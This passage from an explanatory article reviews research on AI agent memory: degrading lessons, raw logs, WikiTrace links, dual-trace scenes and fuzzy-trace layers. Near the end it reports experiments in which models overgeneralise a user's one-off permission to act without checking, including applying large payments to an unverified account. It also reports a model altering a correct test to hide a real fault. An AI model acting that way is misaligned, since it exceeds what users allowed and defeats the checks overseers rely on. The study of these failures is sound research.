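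| BeliefMem with only the likeliest conclusion | 22.6 | 28.7% |
| Best other system | 41.0 (Mem0) | 54.0% (ReadAgent) |

The figure for Mem0 comes from its developers, and it scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it. Most of BeliefMem's advantage on ALFWorld seems to come from keeping rival conclusions, but showing the probabilities mattered more on LoCoMo. However, the version of BeliefMem with only the most likely conclusion did worse than some other systems that also store one conclusion, such as Mem0, which succeeded in 39.8% of the ALFWorld tasks. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much an ordinary memory would gain from storing rival conclusions.

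The ALFWorld result also doesn't show whether agents can correct their own notes, because the researchers built the memory from expert runs before the test began. In a more direct test, they gave the system ten more observations, some accurate and some misleading, about each of 102 seriously flawed conclusions. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that kept only one conclusion. It needed new observations to do this, and without them "approved" and "only asked" would have kept the probabilities the agent first gave them.

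BeliefMem can also preserve only the doubts an agent has. An agent unsure how to read "What about a refund?" would store both conclusions, but one that confidently misread it would store only "approved", probably at 0.9. Later sessions would then have even less reason to ask the owner.

### What the Village agents built

On 25 May 2026, AI Digest asked the agents in the AI Village to improve their memories. The agents couldn't change how their sessions worked, but they could set up external stores. The staff pointed out that they would have to remember to use them. According to the model-written summary of the day, many of the agents independently came up with much the same design, in which a short internal memory pointed to a larger store on GitHub, a website that hosts files with their version histories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its internal memory by 95%, to 823 words.

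Claude Opus 4.7 aimed to fix a failure from the previous week, when it sent the same feedback twice even though its memory contained a rule to prevent this. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 responded by writing a program that blocks a chat message until the agent has filled in a note with four fields. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had recently confused some dates, built a safeguard against repeating that mistake.

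Opus 4.7 also wrote self-tests, which found real defects, but these tested whether the agent could find a note when it needed one. The false refund note would pass such a test as easily as a true note. The same day, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that someone was attacking its file system, but the summary attributes the trouble to an ordinary disk problem. A note of that report would also pass. The summary doesn't mention any test of whether a note was true.

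GPT-5.5's program comes closest to a useful check on the refund note because it makes an agent stop before acting. A similar program could require the client's exact words before the agent pays a refund. The agent couldn't copy those words from its note, so it would have to ask the owner or make them up.

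## Does storing a second record give an agent the missing check?

If the customer-service agent had kept a log of its session on 3 March, it could have looked up the owner's message before paying the refund. The log would contain the question "What about a refund?", while the note records an approval. The agent would then have two conflicting traces and a good reason to trust the log over the note, because the log contains the message the note was based on.

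Other second records are less independent of the note than a log, so they can reveal fewer errors.

| Second record | Agent misread the message when writing the note | A later rewrite changed the note | Agent never saw the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited log | Can reveal the error | Can reveal the error | Can't reveal it |
| Second text from the same session | Probably repeats the error | Can reveal the error | Can't reveal it |
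| Second text written later from the note | Repeats the error | Can reveal only changes made after it | Can't reveal it |

These are only the errors that a comparison could reveal. The agent still has to make the comparison. Most experiments on second records measured how many tasks agents completed, which only indirectly measures how many false notes they corrected.

### Lessons that get worse with revision

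*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents lose when they keep lessons instead of logs. It compared two ways of consolidating the same experience. In one-pass consolidation, a model reads all the logs together and writes its lessons once. In streamed consolidation, it writes lessons from the first few logs, then revises them as it reads each new batch. An agent at work usually has to use streamed consolidation because its experience arrives a little at a time.

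The clearest test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions, had it write lessons about the same 19 puzzles, and tested it on them again. With one-pass lessons it still solved all 19 even after 50 rounds, but with streamed lessons it was solving only 10 (52.6%) by the tenth round.

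Some of this fall could be chance, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. So the researchers also ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. The model's average score was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of streamed lessons and 38.5% after ten rounds.

After the first round, the model's average score fell by 3.4 points, and it failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. If the lessons didn't affect the other 22 puzzles, the model had previously solved those 11 only about one time in ten, so failing them every time was a small decline. The 20-point drop after ten rounds is harder to dismiss as chance, since scores typically varied by only about five points from run to run.

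Newer models had similar trouble even when they could freely inspect, revise and delete their notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, over 400 steps, it peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% without memory to a peak of 58% and then fell to 48%, and it was the only one of four models to finish above its score without memory. Zhang and colleagues also tried an automatic method for improving the prompt, which recovered part of GPT-5.4's loss by telling the model to distrust its memory.

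### Why revision loses the details

On a web page with the same title as the paper, Zhang shows how one lesson changed. The puzzle was to recolour the largest object in a grid. In the first round, GPT-5 mini wrote a lesson that gave "max size" as an example of what to look for. By the fiftieth round, the lesson was to find the maximum of some unspecified numeric attribute, which was still correct but no longer much use.

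Zhang argues that this happens because a model revises a lesson by generating a new one that is likely given the old one, rather than by copying the old one. The next revision then starts from the new lesson. Specific facts, such as which colour or which object, are the most likely to drop out because they are the hardest to predict from the rest of the text. After many revisions, the lesson resembles what the model would generate as a good lesson. A log doesn't change in this way because nobody regenerates it.

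The researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update to test which part of the process causes the damage. The model saw the same material in the same order every time.

| What the model could do at each update | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Revise its notes freely | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
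| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call editing the most damaging single step. But banning edits gained 20.8 points (first row versus third) and hiding the old notes gained 20 points (second row versus fourth), so letting the agent see its old notes seems about as harmful as letting it edit.

If independence matters, it makes sense that hiding the old notes helped. A model that can see its old lesson can interpret new evidence to fit it, so the new lesson partly repeats the old one. A lesson that the model writes from the new evidence alone can contradict the old one. Even these separate lessons scored 6.6 points below the raw records, so the model lost something useful when it first wrote each lesson.

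### When agents can keep the originals

The same researchers gave agents two stores, one for raw episodes (puzzles with their solutions) and one for general lessons. At each step, an agent could keep an episode, delete an entry or consolidate several episodes into a lesson. The agents filled the episode store quickly and wrote few lessons. They were about twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate at every step and couldn't keep any episodes.

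This shows that raw episodes are valuable, but not that the agents used them to check their lessons. Agents that could keep and delete episodes but couldn't write lessons did at least as well as those with both stores. When the researchers let an agent with both stores read only its lessons, its accuracy fell back to what it had been with no memory. The episodes seem to have replaced the lessons as the agents' main record, leaving little for the lessons to add.

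Raw logs also did well against published systems for writing lessons. On the ALFWorld household tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 90% with all the logs in its prompt. With lessons from each of three systems, its success rate ranged from 58% to 85%. The advantage was less consistent on AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs by writing code that operates apps. There, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with one system's lessons, succeeding 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the best selection of logs.

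### Lessons with links to their sources

An agent can't reread every log before every decision, so *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* proposes a system called WikiTrace that keeps both lessons and logs and connects them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* describes three layers:

- An insight is a short lesson about what to do and when.
- A compilation explains why a particular run succeeded or failed.
- The trajectory is the unedited log of that run.

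A model reads each log once and writes the compilation and up to three insights. Nobody merges or revises them, so the insights can contradict each other, and each one keeps its link to a single run. At the start of a new task, the agent receives all the insights and a list of the three most similar past runs. Its instructions are to follow a link whenever an action fails, or if an insight lacks a detail, conflicts with another insight or comes from a failed run.

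One of the paper's examples shows why the link could help. An ALFWorld task asks the agent to look at a vase under a desk lamp. An older memory system, ExpeL, had produced a rule that such a task is complete once the object is beside the lit lamp. An agent with this rule turned on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and wrongly declared the task done. In one of the runs ExpeL had drawn the rule from, the lamp was already on with a pencil beside it, and the task continued until the agent picked up the pencil. ExpeL's agent had no access to the log of that run.

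The researchers tested WikiTrace with DeepSeek V4 Flash on eight sets of tasks and compared it with an agent that had the same insights but no links. To see whether memory did any harm, they also counted how often each agent failed tasks that it usually completed without memory.

| | Average score | Failed tasks it usually completed without memory |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Insights alone | 87.0 | 6.5% |
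| Insights with links (WikiTrace) | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The 9.7% in the first row comes from running the agent again without memory, so it measures how often the agent fails such tasks by chance. The agent failed less often with either kind of memory. Bad insights caused only some of the remaining failures. Across WikiTrace and four other memory systems, an AI judge examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had completed all three times without memory. It traced only 52% of them to something in memory that the agent had followed. False or misapplied insights caused 26 failures in the agent with insights alone and 13 in WikiTrace.

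### How much of the benefit comes from checking

Besides lacking links, the agent with insights alone didn't receive the instructions about when to check an insight. Those instructions could have made WikiTrace more cautious even if it never opened a source, and there is some evidence that they did. On three of the sets of benchmarks, in runs where WikiTrace opened no compilation or log, it still scored between 0.6 and 12.4 points higher than the agent without links and reported using fewer insights.

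WikiTrace's lead was 1.6 to 4.7 points larger in runs where it opened a source. But the agent chose when to look, so these runs may have differed in other ways. A fairer comparison would give the agent without links the same advice to doubt its insights.

The judge also labelled why the agent had opened a source and how it used it. In 24% of the runs that opened one, the agent revised an insight, which is close to what a second trace is for. In another 14% it added a detail that the insight had left out, and in 4% it found a fact that no insight covered. In about half, the source either confirmed the agent's plan or made no difference. WikiTrace's lead over the agent without links was 10.4 points when it opened a source because something had gone wrong or seemed doubtful, and 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong or seemed doubtful. The labels depend on the agent's stated reasoning, which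 may not be what changed its behaviour.

These figures count a run as having opened a source even if the agent read only the compilation. The compilation is a much weaker check than the log, because the same model writes the compilation and the insights together from one reading of the run. If the model blames a failure on the wrong action, the compilation will probably support the false insight. The log contains the actions, but it has only one label for the whole run, "success" or "failure", which doesn't identify the action responsible.

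WikiTrace's advantage over insights alone was also smaller with another model, GLM-5.3-flash, which averaged 71.2 without memory, 90.9 with insights and 92.7 with WikiTrace on three of the eight sets. Most of the improvement in both tests therefore came from good lessons, and the links added a little more.

### An invented scene beside each fact

Stern and Nadel (2026), in *Drawing on Memory*, give an agent a second record of a different kind. They start from a psychological finding that people remember a word better if they draw it than if they write it down. Drawing makes people commit to details, such as where things are and what they look like, which can later help them recall the word. A text-only agent can't draw, so Stern and Nadel have it write a scene.

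Suppose a user mentions raising $200 at a church bake sale and finishing a five-kilometre charity run in 35 minutes. The agent stores these facts in a structured entry. It then writes a second entry describing a scene in which a race number marked "Finished: 35:00" is pinned to a corkboard next to a church bulletin with "$200 raised" circled. The user never mentioned a corkboard. Each such scene ends with a warning that it is "Not evidence".

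Stern and Nadel call the method dual-trace encoding and tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a collection of 4,575 conversations. One version of the agent wrote facts and scenes, and the other wrote only facts. On the 99 questions that both versions answered, the one with scenes was right 73.7% of the time and the other 53.5%. The version with scenes got 22 questions right that the other got wrong, and missed two that the other got right.

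| Type of question | Facts and scenes | Facts only |
|---|---|---|
| One fact from one conversation | 75% | 75% |
| Facts from several conversations | 50% | 20% |
| Facts that had changed | 80% | 55% |
| The order or timing of events | 65% | 25% |

Scenes helped only when the agent had to find, combine or order several memories. This fits the idea that scenes give the agent more ways to find and connect entries. The agent also has to rebuild the scene before it answers, which may help too. Stern and Nadel note that their experiment can't separate the effect of rebuilding the scene from the effect of writing it.

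A scene is almost useless for checking whether its fact is true. If the agent had misread the finishing time as 25 minutes, it would have put 25 minutes on the race number too. Likewise, the scene for the false refund note might show the owner's message with a green tick beside it. However, if someone later changed the fact to $2,000, the $200 in the scene could reveal the change, as could an earlier version of the note. The corkboard and the green tick can't reveal anything, because they don't come from the event.

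Stern and Nadel describe one case in which a scene seemed to help correct an error. The agent had to say which of two hobby projects a user had started first, and it named the wrong one. It then noticed that the scene for that project included a date and described the other project as "already on a shelf nearby", partly built some weeks earlier, so it corrected its answer. The error was in the agent's reasoning, and its stored facts may have been right. If the agent had invented the half-built project on the shelf, it would have reached the right answer by luck.

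The instructions for using scenes are more worrying. The agent is instructed to answer with high confidence when it finds a fact together with its scene, and with medium confidence when it finds only the fact. But it wrote scenes for most of the conversations it stored, whether or not it had understood them correctly. A false memory therefore gets as vivid a scene as a true one, and the agent becomes more confident in both.

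### Agents with gist and verbatim layers

In *From Verbatim to Gist*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between gist and verbatim traces more directly, basing a memory for agents that watch long videos on fuzzy-trace theory. The bottom layer of their system, MM-Mem, keeps short clips with captions. The middle layer groups clips into events, and the top layer is a network of people, objects and ideas, with pointers back to the events. Pictures serve mainly as the verbatim trace and text mainly as the gist trace.

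MM-Mem derives its upper layers from its lower ones, whereas the traces in fuzzy-trace theory form in parallel. This makes MM-Mem's text a poor check on its video, though the reverse check still works well because the text can't have affected the video.

When someone asks a question, the agent starts at the top and goes down only if it remains unsure. It assigns a probability p to each possible answer and calculates the entropy of these probabilities:

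H = −Σ p × log p

Entropy (H) is high when the agent considers several answers about equally likely and low when it strongly favours one. With four possible answers, H is 1.39 if they all seem equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each (using natural logarithms). The agent stops searching once H falls below a set threshold, or once several more searches have barely reduced it.

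Consulting the detailed record only when the agent has doubts saves time, but it leaves confident errors unchecked. If the text layer wrongly records that a man left with a blue bag, the agent may answer "blue" with 97% confidence and never look at the clip. Such errors most need checking, and they resemble the self-consistent errors that uncertainty-based detectors missed.

MM-Mem's bottom layer is also incomplete. It keeps clips from around the moments when the picture changes most, so a small object in a still scene may be missing from every layer, much as the cyclist was missing from all of the learner driver's traces.

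*Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent decide when to look back at the history of its task. The system stores long-term notes, the text currently in front of the model and the full task history separately. One of the agent's seven memory operations restores a chosen part of the history to its current text. This could help an agent that has summarised an early observation too briefly and later needs the original. But the history covers only the current task, so it couldn't settle a question about a refund from a previous one.

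Despite the name, nothing verifies the memory while the agent is working. During training, two AI judges score the agent's memory operations, partly on whether the evidence supports them and whether the final notes are consistent. The designers remove the judges after training. This training may improve the agent's notes, but the agent still has no independent check on any particular note.

### Accurate transcripts can also mislead

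An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from a perfect record. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave a model a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The model then wrote a note for future sessions. In one note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

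The researchers later gave the model simulated tasks where it should check with the user before acting. One task was to apply settings that would send about $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten attempts without memory, but applied the settings in all ten when it had the note.

Storing the original conversation as a second trace may not prevent this mistake, even though the conversation shows that the user was talking about a single deletion. When other copies of the models received the transcript instead of a note, some of them overgeneralised from that too. The table shows how often five Claude models acted without checking in 100 everyday scenarios.

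| | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Transcripts were usually safer than notes, and sometimes much safer. In another experiment, models spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests, then encountered a correct test that had caught a real fault. Sonnet 5 altered the correct test to hide the fault 82% of the time when it had its own notes, 1% when it had transcripts of the same sessions, and 3% when it had no memory.

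But transcripts lost this advantage in some tasks. When the task was to apply a batch of decisions that someone had supposedly reviewed, and one of them was harmful, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time, whether it had a transcript or a note. Liang and colleagues can't yet explain why batches are different.

An agent can overgeneralise when it writes a note or when it reads one. A judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said, so a transcript could have revealed many writing errors. A transcript can't correct reading errors, because the record is already right and the model applies it to the wrong situation. Narrower notes didn't help much with this either. Those in the narrower part of the judge's scale led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

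No agent in these experiments received the note and the transcript together. Comparing the two might have made the difference in scope more obvious than reading either alone. But the same model would have read both, and if it takes "no need to check with me" as a general rule, it may see no conflict between them. Similarly, if the customer-service agent misread "What about a refund?" as an approval in March, it may well make the same mistake when it reads the log.

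### What the log leaves out

A log also contains only what reached the agent. In the spreadsheet example, a log would show that the agent had opened only 20 of the 300 rows, which is enough to disprove the note "spreadsheet verified". It wouldn't show whether there was an error in row 250. The agent could find that out only by reopening the spreadsheet, provided it still exists and nobody has changed it.

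A log's contents also depend on who designed it. The island agents wrote their own event log and left gaps in it, which a harness avoids if it saves every command and result automatically. But if the harness saves only what the agent wrote about a screenshot, the image is lost and the log keeps any mistake the agent made in reading it.

Complete logs soon become too long to read in full. Zhang and colleagues favour raw records for today's models, but they don't think agents can rely on them indefinitely, because the history keeps growing and it is hard to generalize across many separate episodes. WikiTrace handles the length by putting the short insights in the prompt and leaving the logs in files. But the list of insights grows too, and its designers haven't tested a memory too large to show the agent in full.

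An agent that doesn't read everything needs a reason to open a particular log. Even with explicit instructions and easy access, WikiTrace's agents opened a compilation or a log in only 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. WikiTrace cost only about 17% more per task than insights alone, but the agents mostly had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

Nothing about the refund note would prompt an agent to check it against the second record. The note isn't missing a detail, it doesn't conflict with another note, and it comes from a session that seemed to go well. No action would fail either, because the payment system would accept the refund and the customer would be pleased to get it.
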